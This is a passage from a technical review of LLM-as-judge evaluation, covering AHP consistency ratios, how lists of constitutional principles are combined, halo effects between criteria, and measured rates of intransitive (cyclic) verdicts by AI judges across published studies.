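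Another drawback is the number of queries. Comparing each pair of criteria in both orders takes K(K − 1) queries per round for K criteria, or 240 for 16 criteria. GPT-4.1 read between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens (word fragments) per prompt, depending on the benchmark. The weights don't depend on the responses, so a developer who scores many responses to the same prompt only has to compute them once.

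### Other AHP systems built on language models

Language models sometimes fail the test when they state strengths themselves, although newer models seem to pass more often. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2AHP*, had three models weight criteria for choosing a family hotel. Without any correction, these were the results:

| Model | Matrices with a ratio below 0.1 | Average ratio | Highest ratio |
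|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 0.04 | 0.32 |

A ratio of 1.39 means the answers were less consistent than random answers are on average. The experiment covered one decision and five runs per model, so the pass rates are rough estimates.

People don't necessarily do better. For *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) built a set of human legal decisions by having pairs of law students, trained by an expert, define criteria and compare them. They discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. They also asked language models to go through the AHP steps before answering legal questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did noticeably worse than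 without AHP.

Some systems adjust the matrices until they pass. *CritLens* (2026), a system that helps people choose products from reviews, looks for nearby values on Saaty's scale that bring the ratio down to 0.1, and it succeeded with all 117 matrices in an experiment. Because the ratio doesn't identify the faulty comparison, CritLens also shows users where the direct and indirect comparisons disagree and lets them change an answer. Wu and colleagues combine the answers of several model instances, find the weights that fit them most closely, and rebuild the matrix from those weights. All of their matrices passed, even with the smallest model. But a matrix built from weights is consistent by definition, apart from rounding to Saaty's scale, so the 100% pass rate is evidence about the optimizer rather than the model's judgment. In a test on the hotel task, a measure of how well the system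 ranked the best hotels fell from 0.993 to 0.977 without the optimization.

In another system, the ratio tests nothing about a judge's priorities. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, never ask a model which criterion matters more. They have a small model score texts on each criterion and measure how well the scores separate good texts from bad ones, such as product reviews with many or few helpful votes. This gives each criterion a number d between 0 and 1. If dᵢ is at least as large as dⱼ, the matrix entry is

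aᵢⱼ = 1 + 8(dᵢ − dⱼ),

and the opposite entry is its reciprocal.

The criterion with the higher number always wins, so cycles are impossible. In random samples of their data, Bang and colleagues found average ratios of 0.012 to 0.017 and a maximum of 0.039. The formula almost guarantees such results. With three criteria, the worst case is d = 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives entries of 5, 5 and 9 and a ratio of 0.101. The formula would produce nearly consistent strengths even if the model's scores were meaningless, so the small ratios are weak evidence for the method. Better evidence is that its totals agreed with the number of helpful votes more closely than a linear regression did, with rank correlations of up to 0.43 against 0.38.

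*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio to decide how much to trust a judge. Its system, DualJudge, combines a direct score for each response with a score based on AHP weights. It accepts matrices with a ratio of up to 0.15 and repairs or regenerates the others. The AHP score gets a weight of exp(−7 × CR), where CR is the ratio, and the direct score gets the remaining weight. The AHP score therefore makes up about 70% of the combined score at a ratio of 0.05 and about 35% at 0.15.

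On 620 pairs from JudgeBench, with scores from 1 to 10, DualJudge raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, the weakest judge, from 69.8% to as much as 77.6%. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, got 87.4% with direct scores alone and at best 87.2% with DualJudge, though it gained about a point when scores ran from 1 to 5. These comparisons show that AHP can help weaker judges, but they don't isolate the effect of giving consistent matrices more weight. Another problem is that a judge that can't decide which principles matter more, and so calls every pair equally important, gets a consistency ratio of zero. The formula then gives all the weight to the AHP score and none to the direct score.

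## Does it matter whether the judge sees one principle at a time or all at once?

It matters because judges often change their verdict on one principle when the prompt also contains others, and a judge's overall verdict on a list of principles often differs from the majority of its verdicts on the separate principles. A developer also needs separate verdicts to tell whether a cycle arose within one principle or from combining several.

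### Three ways to use a list

*Constitutional AI* drew one principle at random for each comparison and recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each response, not just the winner. The reward model therefore learned something close to an average over the principles, and averaged probabilities can form a cycle even when each principle is consistent on its own.

The researchers reported that drawing from all 16 principles made the reward model "notably more robust" than always using the same one, but this was a qualitative impression and they gave no figures. In an earlier stage of training, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own responses, the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. We can't learn much from either finding about conflicts between principles, because all 16 concerned harmlessness and many were quite similar.

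Another practice is to judge each principle separately and combine the verdicts by a fixed rule. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has 15 criteria per task. The judge receives a response and one criterion, answers pass or fail, and never sees the other 14, so it can't excuse a failure on one criterion because of a success on another. A formula then turns the 15 answers into a score.

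The third practice is to show the judge the whole list and ask for one overall verdict, which takes a single query. A common compromise is to show the whole list but ask for a verdict on each item. *RubricEval* (2026) found this less accurate than a separate query for each criterion, though cheaper and faster.

### One list, different verdicts

Clifford, Amir and colleagues measured how much the rule for combining principles matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, three datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. A language model read some of the choices and wrote principles that might explain them, such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity." The researchers kept 30 principles per list and repeated the experiment with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and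 GPT-5.4-mini.

They then applied each list to new pairs in two ways. In one, the model chose response A, response B or "not applicable" for each principle, and the majority won. In the other, the model read the whole list and picked the better response overall. The two verdicts agreed on 73.4% of pairs, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and model. Random verdicts would agree half the time, so this is about halfway between chance and full agreement.

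The overall verdict also predicted people's choices more accurately than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge was filling gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences. If so, some of the verdict's accuracy came from those preferences rather than from the principles.

Part of the disagreement probably has a simpler cause, which is that the principles were narrow. On average, each applied to about 17% of the test pairs, so only about five of the 30 counted toward the majority vote on a typical pair. When the vote was tied, response A was chosen by default, which is no better than guessing.

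The researchers also tried discarding weak principles early and rewriting middling ones, using examples where those principles had failed. This raised agreement between the two rules to 78.4%, though they still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs. The majority vote predicted people's choices almost as well as the other rule, at 64.6% against 65.5%. The new principles each applied to about half of the pairs, so a typical pair received about 15 votes. Many also contain exceptions, such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". An exception like this is a small part of a combining rule, because it gives one consideration priority over another.

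Models don't always interpret the same principle the same way either. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they favoured the same response in 72.2% of cases, or 73.0% with the rewritten principles. When one model judged again using the original principles, it agreed with itself in 80.5% of cases. The gap between different models and a single model, which Clifford and colleagues stress, is about eight points, less than half the 19.5% rate at which a model disagreed with itself. The newest models tested were small, so larger current models may be more consistent.

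### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

As Razeghi pointed out, a list of principles doesn't settle conflicts between them. If three principles each favour one of two responses, a rule for combining them must specify whether each principle prevails when the other two oppose it. That makes three yes-or-no choices, so eight rules fit the same list, assuming that a rule follows unanimous verdicts and treats the two responses alike. One is majority vote, and three others always follow a single principle. With five principles there are 32,768 rules, even before allowing for ties, principles that don't apply, or priorities that change with the prompt.

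When a developer asks for an overall verdict, the judge has to settle all these cases, and it may do so differently from one pair to the next. This can produce a cycle even if the judge assesses honesty and harmlessness correctly. A developer who publishes the list of principles has therefore published only part of the rule, because the rankings also depend on the model that applies the principles and the method of combining the verdicts.

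The choices themselves don't determine a single list of principles, either. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote principles largely about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Overall verdicts based on the two lists predicted people's choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%.

### When annotators go against every principle

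The combining rule should matter least when no principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues tested whether annotators follow the principles in these cases. They took the pairs on which their 21 principles were in consensus and counted how often an annotator with a preference chose the response that no principle favoured:

| Annotator | HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
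| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

GPT-4o supplied the verdicts on the 21 principles, so its own figures show only that its general preference matches those verdicts. The human figures are hard to interpret because some of the 28.9% may be GPT-4o's mistakes. People may also have had good reasons that weren't on the list of principles, which came from a different project. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong.

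The 21 principles may cover almost everything that affects GPT-4o's general preference, which would explain its near-perfect agreement with itself. Alternatively, its general preference may have influenced its verdicts on the principles, and therefore the consensus.

### Inferring priorities from conflicts

When principles conflict, an annotator's choices give some evidence about which ones matter more. For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues calculated the share of conflicts in which the annotator sided with each one. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these shares, comparing principles instead of responses and giving more influence to pairs that conflicted more often. The model gives each principle a weight, like a chess player's Elo rating, and the difference between two weights predicts how often the annotator sides with each principle when they conflict.

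The human annotators of the Anthropic data gave the highest priority to "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty". They gave the lowest to "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech", which makes sense for a dataset about harmlessness. GPT-4o prioritized about 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators.

This method cannot detect a cycle in an annotator's priorities, because it assumes there isn't one. Priorities in a symmetrical cycle would get equal weights, like the response scores in the example from Dong and colleagues. To find the cycle, a tester has to look at the shares for each pair of principles before fitting any weights.

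The method can also find priorities that an annotator doesn't have. Suppose a judge weighs three principles equally and follows the majority. Out of every 100 conflicts, helpfulness is outvoted in 60, harmlessness in 30 and honesty in 10. Honesty and helpfulness disagree in the 70 conflicts where either is outvoted, and honesty wins 60 of them, so its odds against helpfulness are 6 to 1. By the same reasoning, honesty beats harmlessness by 3 to 1, and harmlessness beats helpfulness by 2 to 1.

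These odds fit the model exactly, since 3 × 2 = 6, and the weights rank honesty first and helpfulness last. But the judge gave every principle one vote, and helpfulness comes last only because it agrees with the fewest other principles. This could easily happen with a list like that of Buyl and colleagues, where several principles are about avoiding similar kinds of harm.

Even a single choice can be hard to explain. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two responses politely asked for clarification, and an annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator said the shorter one sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, but an observer might have concluded that the annotator values detail.

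### Does an overall impression leak into separate verdicts?

Separate verdicts on each principle are useful only if the judge reaches them independently. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a lack of such independence in human ratings, now called the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) explains that an overall evaluation influences judgments of individual attributes, even when there is good evidence that the attributes are independent.

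Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo effects in 12 models that marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so a correlation between the marks would be weak evidence of a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty. The remaining variation in the marks still correlated across skills, by 0.26 on average and by up to 0.49 for one judge.

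In an exploratory test of six cheaper judges, asking about each skill in a separate query roughly halved the halo effect. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge did not improve. On two sets of English essays, the more affected of two trained human markers showed a halo effect at least as strong as any model's.

Other criteria in the prompt can also change a verdict directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on one criterion at a time with verdicts on a whole checklist in a single query. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain these changes, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.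 In one example, reordering the criteria was enough to change a verdict. The changes are evidence that the verdicts depend on one another, but not necessarily of a halo, because they need not move verdicts towards the judge's overall impression.

The format may matter less for some purposes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine human-labelled datasets, presenting the principles both one at a time and all at once. Their main conclusions were the same either way. But they were testing whether cheap classifiers could replace the judges, and overall accuracy can stay similar even when many individual verdicts change.

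Separate queries don't remove the problem completely, because the judge still reads the same responses each time. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time, and then had 25 models do the same. In some comparisons, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. The study measured how often each model also favoured different answers on at least one such pair of criteria. The best model did so in 66.5% of these comparisons on open-ended tasks, and the best on reasoning tasks did so in 84.4%.

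Judging each criterion by coin flip would probably score above 66.5%. The open-ended questions had about three criteria each on average. If three criteria split two to one, three coin flips would register a conflict 75% of the time, because they all land on the same side only a quarter of the time. The models' verdicts on different criteria evidently tended to favour the same answer. The lowest score, 16.5%, came from UnifiedReward-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on overall preferences. The general model they started from scored 36.1%. Two other judges fine-tuned from that model scored slightly higher than it did, so training on overall preferences doesn't always lower the score.

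Verdicts on different criteria can also agree because a response really is good or bad in several ways at once. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a single quality score explained 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between verdicts on different criteria. Such responses would produce this pattern, but so would leakage.

### How leakage hides a cycle

Leakage pulls the rankings under different principles towards one another, which leaves fewer conflicts and makes cycles rarer. Take the rankings from the back-pain example (ABC for helpfulness, BCA for honesty and CAB for harmlessness), again with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Now suppose that the judge's overall impression is A first, B second and C third, and that each score it gives is half the correct score and half this impression:

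| Principle | A | B | C | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Honesty | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B, A, C |
| Harmlessness | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A, C, B |

Two of the three rankings put A over B, two put B over C, and all three put A over C. The cycle has disappeared, and the combined ranking matches the judge's overall impression. This happens whenever the impression makes up more than a third of each score. A developer would find no contradiction within any principle's ranking or in the majority vote, even though the principles produce a cycle when applied correctly.

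The earlier calculation with random rankings showed that cycles are rarer when principles tend to produce the same ranking. This is true whether the rankings agree because of real quality or because an impression leaked from one verdict into another. A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence that the principles fit together, unless the developer has also checked that the verdicts are separate.

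Clifford and colleagues' experiment may have this problem. Their models voted on all the principles in one query, with an instruction to choose the response that "fits better overall" when uncertain. This setup could have pushed the votes towards the overall verdict. With separate queries, the two rules might have agreed on fewer than 73% of pairs.

Leakage from the judge's overall impression into its verdicts on each principle hides cycles only if that impression is consistent. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A overall, the same cycle can appear in its verdicts on every principle. A tester would then find a cycle in the honesty verdicts that has little to do with honesty.

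A developer can test for leakage by changing one quality of a response and leaving the others alone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* similarly adds a favourable or unfavourable description of one attribute and checks whether the model's rating of an unrelated attribute changes. To test a judge, the developer could insert a wrong date into a response and ask the judge which version is more polite. Both versions are equally polite, so if the judge regularly prefers the one with the right date, accuracy is affecting its verdicts on politeness.

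## How often do AI judges produce cycles?

Most strong AI judges form cycles in fewer than 5% of triples, compared with 25% for a judge that picks every verdict at random. Weak judges can exceed 20% if the count also includes contradictory ties. Even a low rate matters when ranking many responses. A set of eight responses contains 56 triples, and in one test about half of the sets of eight had at least one cycle.

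### Counting cyclic triples

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 that the number of cyclic triples depends only on how many comparisons each response wins. If a judge compares every pair of n responses without ties, and response i wins sᵢ times, the number is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all the triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with sᵢ wins beats both others in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of responses it beats. Subtracting these triples for every response leaves the cyclic ones.

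Suppose four responses, which form four triples, have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Each response with two wins accounts for one triple without a cycle, and the responses with one win account for none, so 4 − 2 = 2 triples are cyclic. If the responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins instead, 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 triples are cyclic, so the verdicts fit a ranking.

Four responses can have at most two cyclic triples. For n responses, the maximum is n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to this maximum, so it is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient for AI judges because it requires neither known correct answers nor a statistical model of the judge.

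For large sets, a tester can compare a sample of the pairs and check for cycles in the complete triples, those whose three pairs were all sampled. Pokharel and colleagues had judges rank households for housing support and sampled 40% of the pairs. Only 6.4% of triples are complete at that rate (0.4³), but with 325 households that is still about 360,000 triples.

### Chance and the size of the set

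A cycle rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often cycles would occur by chance. If a judge chose the winner of each pair by coin toss, three responses would form a cycle 25% of the time. Four responses make six pairs, so the tosses have 64 possible outcomes. Twenty-four of these match a ranking of the four responses, and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle.

The rate also depends on whether a study counts triples or whole sets. Suppose a judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time and its errors are independent:

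| What the tester counts | Coin tosses | Judge that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triples | 25% | 9% |
| Sets of four with a cycle | 62.5% | 25% |
| Sets of eight with a cycle | Over 99.9% | 88% |

The judge is equally consistent in all three rows. A test that checks only whether a whole dataset contains a cycle will almost always find one. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the same kind of judge on sets of eight to twelve responses and found a cycle in 95% of the sets, so they compare judges only on sets of four.

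One rate can't be converted exactly into another, because a single reversed verdict can produce several cycles. In a ranking of eight responses, reversing the verdict between the first and the last creates six cyclic triples, while reversing the verdict between two neighbours creates none because they just swap places.

The coefficient of consistency doesn't remove the effect of set size either. A judge that decides each comparison by coin toss averages 0.5 with four responses, 0.3 with eight and close to 0 with hundreds.

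The rate of cycles expected by chance is different again for group votes, because each voter's own ranking is consistent. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphic designs, random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1% of cases. The designers' votes produced cycles at or below this rate on all nine aspects of design, and significantly below it on four.

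### One criterion at a time

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) is the closest test of judges that apply a single principle. It used 30 articles from the SummEval dataset, each with summaries by eight systems. Four judges compared every pair of summaries, in separate queries for coherence, consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article), fluency and relevance. The judges could not declare a tie. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of triples that were cyclic and the second is the share of articles with at least one cycle.

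| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% / 33% | 1.2% / 37% | 3.3% / 67% | 1.1% / 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% / 50% | 2.5% / 57% | 2.4% / 60% | 2.3% / 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% / 50% | 3.6% / 63% | 3.4% / 53% | 2.9% / 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% / 47% | 1.3% / 43% | 2.6% / 53% | 2.0% / 53% |

All of these rates are far below chance, but the cycles cluster in certain articles. Mistral's verdicts on coherence contained at least one cycle in 50% of articles, compared with about 90% if the cycles had been spread at random over all triples. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. The maximum is 20, and random verdicts would produce 14 on average, so Mistral's verdicts on that article were no more consistent than guesses. The average rate of 4.1% does not show this clustering, so Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting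 the share of articles with a cycle and the spread of rates between articles.

Judges produced cycles on the most articles when comparing summaries for fluency (58% on average), followed by consistency (50%), relevance (48%) and coherence (45%). Nearly all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so judges that could not declare a tie often had to choose between summaries that were about equally fluent.

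Gupta and Kumar conclude that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge, but their cycle rates don't support this. The share of cyclic triples varies less between criteria than between judges. It ranges from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency when averaged over the four judges, and from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral when averaged over the four criteria. Their main evidence for the conclusion is a separate test that compared judges' scores with human scores.

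It is also unclear whether the order of presentation affected the results, because Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times but don't mention swapping the two summaries. Position bias can create cycles or hide them. For example, if the systems always appeared in the same order, a judge that always picked the first summary would produce a ranking with no cycles.

### Close competitors and ties

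Xu and colleagues studied overall verdicts rather than verdicts on single criteria. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared models' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each pair of responses, the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation, with two queries per order. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

Allowing ties makes many more contradictions possible. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a tie or a loss have 27 possible results. Thirteen of them fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not, but only two of the 14 are cycles. The others are patterns such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. Xu and colleagues' main figures include all 14. They also give figures without the tie band, which count almost only true cycles:

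| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One ahead, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, contradicted itself most often when all three models were about equally good. Without the tie band, it produced cycles on 23 instructions for the three close models and on only two for the models that were far apart in quality. The same trend appeared across all triples of the 20 models in the study. This is inconvenient for developers, who most need a judge to separate models or responses of similar quality.

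GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse than GPT-4-Turbo only when ties count. The order of presentation changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders gave probabilities near 50% and many ties. Without the tie band, its cycle rates were similar to GPT-4-Turbo's. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided these verdicts. Ranking responses by length can't produce cycles, so a bias of this kind would explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo had few.

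The order of presentation also affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. When comparing the three close models, it contradicted itself on 68 instructions (counting ties), and order had changed at least one verdict on 67 of them. Averaging both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer contradictions than showing each pair in a random order.

### Rankings of whole models

Averaging over all the instructions left no outright cycle among the 20 models. But one appeared when Xu and colleagues used a single query per comparison, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

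The averaged results still contained soft contradictions, which make a ranking depend on which model is the fixed opponent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models was the fixed opponent.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. With a correction for response length, the tournament's ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 86.3% with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, compared with 82.1% for AlpacaEval's ranking. The tournament's ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena on 13 of the 190 pairs of models, and AlpacaEval's disagreed on 17.

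The length correction alone reduced AlpacaEval's disagreements from 35 pairs to 17, while the tournament without the correction reduced them only to 30. The tournament used about ten times as many comparisons as comparing against a single opponent requires, so part of its advantage may come from having more data rather than from handling contradictions better.

A smaller version of the tournament matches each new model with opponents whose current scores are close to its own, so the twentieth model faces five opponents instead of 19. Agreement with Chatbot Arena was almost the same as for the full tournament.

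### Newer judges

Liu and colleagues measured the cycle incidence rate, the share of response sets that contain at least one cycle. They used RewardBench 2, which gives four responses to each prompt and labels one as the best. Among five judges, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judges declared ties for about 8% of pairs. A tie counts as no verdict, so the rate excludes the contradictory ties that Xu and colleagues include.

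If there are no ties, a set of four with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples among its four triples. GPT-5.2's 5.0% of sets therefore corresponds to roughly 1.3 to 2.5% of triples, and DeepSeek's 8.2% to roughly 2.1 to 4.1%. These are similar to Gupta and Kumar's rates for triples. The 8.2% is not directly comparable with those rates, or with their 33 to 67% of articles, because it is a share of sets of four.

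The prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Across four prompts, the cycle rate for Qwen3-32B ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%. The prompt with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate, with 76.8% of verdicts correct, compared with 85.7% for the prompt with the most cycles. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form cycles; a judge that declared every pair a tie would have a cycle rate of zero.

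A judge can also make many mistakes and still produce few cycles. With its most accurate prompt, Qwen3-32B was wrong in 14.3% of comparisons between the best response and another. If errors were that common in all six comparisons and independent of one another, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. Only 6.7% did, so many of its errors must be consistent with one another.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher rates of cycles among triples of answers, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It treats a triple as untestable if one answer beats both of the others, because the remaining comparison cannot then create a cycle. If the rates exclude these triples, they are higher than they would be across all triples. The models still differ widely, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, was the most consistent.

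GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the newest of all these judges, and both date from December 2025. Current models may form fewer cycles.

### Scores and written reasoning

Cycles are rarer when the judge scores each response separately, and they are impossible when each response has a single fixed score. But if the judge could give the same response different scores, each with some probability, some ways of comparing responses by these probabilities allow cycles.

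Suppose a judge is equally likely to give response A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A is more likely than not to outscore B, B to outscore C, and C to outscore A. Each does so in five of the nine possible score combinations.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how often this happens. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged six responses to each of 160 prompts from the benchmark MT-Bench, with and without writing a short explanation first. These are the shares of triples that were not transitive, including contradictory ties:

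| Method | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, stated choices | 2.6% | 2.2% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Pairwise, averaged probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Scores, more likely to be higher | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In the top row, a pair counts as a tie if the judge changes its choice when the order of the responses changes. Llama was very sensitive to order, so many of its contradictions probably involve ties, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the middle row, the researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner, which removed most of the contradictions. Developers who can see the judge's probabilities can do this without extra queries.

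Written reasoning increased contradictions in every pairwise comparison, though only slightly for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict commits to one line of reasoning and then states the verdict with near certainty, which can turn a slight preference into a firm one.

Xu and colleagues saw a larger effect with their three close models. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning, the number of instructions with a cycle rose from 23 to 47, even though the order of presentation affected its verdicts less. When it used a checklist of questions about a good response and wrote no reasoning, the number stayed at 23.

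Prompting the judges to reason produced more contradictions but also more accurate verdicts. On MT-Bench, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama's stated choices from 63.0% to 76.2%, and GPT-4o's from 85.6% to 86.3%. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier that gave short explanations, so their results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

### Few cycles but unstable rankings

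A judge can produce no cycles and still be unreliable. If it made up a new random ranking for each run, no run would contain a cycle, but the rankings would differ between runs. A judge could also repeat the same cycles in every run and always produce the same final ranking.

Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when three small open models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of them, but its final rankings were the most stable from run to run on all four. A developer who chose a model by counting cycles within one run would have picked Llama over the more stable Qwen.

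They also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of households increased. They drew the smaller sets at random from the full one, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever model the judge follows. The result is therefore not evidence against a Bradley–Terry model, even though under such a model with evenly spaced scores the share should fall, because longer rankings contain more triples whose members are far apart. It does confirm that a small random sample is enough to estimate the rate.

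### Cycles after combining principles

Of these experiments, only Gupta and Kumar's tests criteria one at a time. Xu, Wang, Liu and their colleagues asked for overall verdicts, so a cycle may come from contradictory verdicts on one criterion or from how the judge combines several. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts ranks safety first, then helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Another gives five criteria with weights from 10 to 30%. With both prompts, the judge returns only its final choice.

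Most judges do not seem to form many more cycles in overall verdicts than on single criteria. On single criteria, Gupta and Kumar found cycles in 0.8 to 4.1% of triples. For overall verdicts, the rates are 0.25 to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo without written reasoning, up to 4.7% for GPT-4o, and roughly 1.3 to 4.1% for the five judges that Liu and colleagues tested. But GPT-4-Turbo reached 5.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, and Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 exceeded 12% in *LFQA-HP-1M*. This is only weak evidence that combining principles adds few cycles, because the judges, the texts and the treatment of ties all differ across the studies.

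A direct test would collect a judge's verdicts under each principle and count the cycles before and after combining them by a fixed rule. Few studies, if any, have published such a count. Gupta and Kumar's data would allow one, since each judge compared the same summaries on four criteria, but their paper reports each criterion separately.

The nearest substitute uses measurements instead of a judge's verdicts. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, took results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and let measures of accuracy and efficiency vote on each pair of models. In formal logic, for example, the measures were accuracy, response time and length of output:

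| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three measures. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That rate counts every subject with at least one cycle, so it doesn't show how common cycles are. Twenty-three models form 1,771 triples, and three random rankings would produce about 98 cycles among them. The rate does show that cycles occur with real measurements, and that a developer who ranks many models by majority vote should expect to find one. Accuracy and speed also conflict more than honesty and helpfulness usually do.

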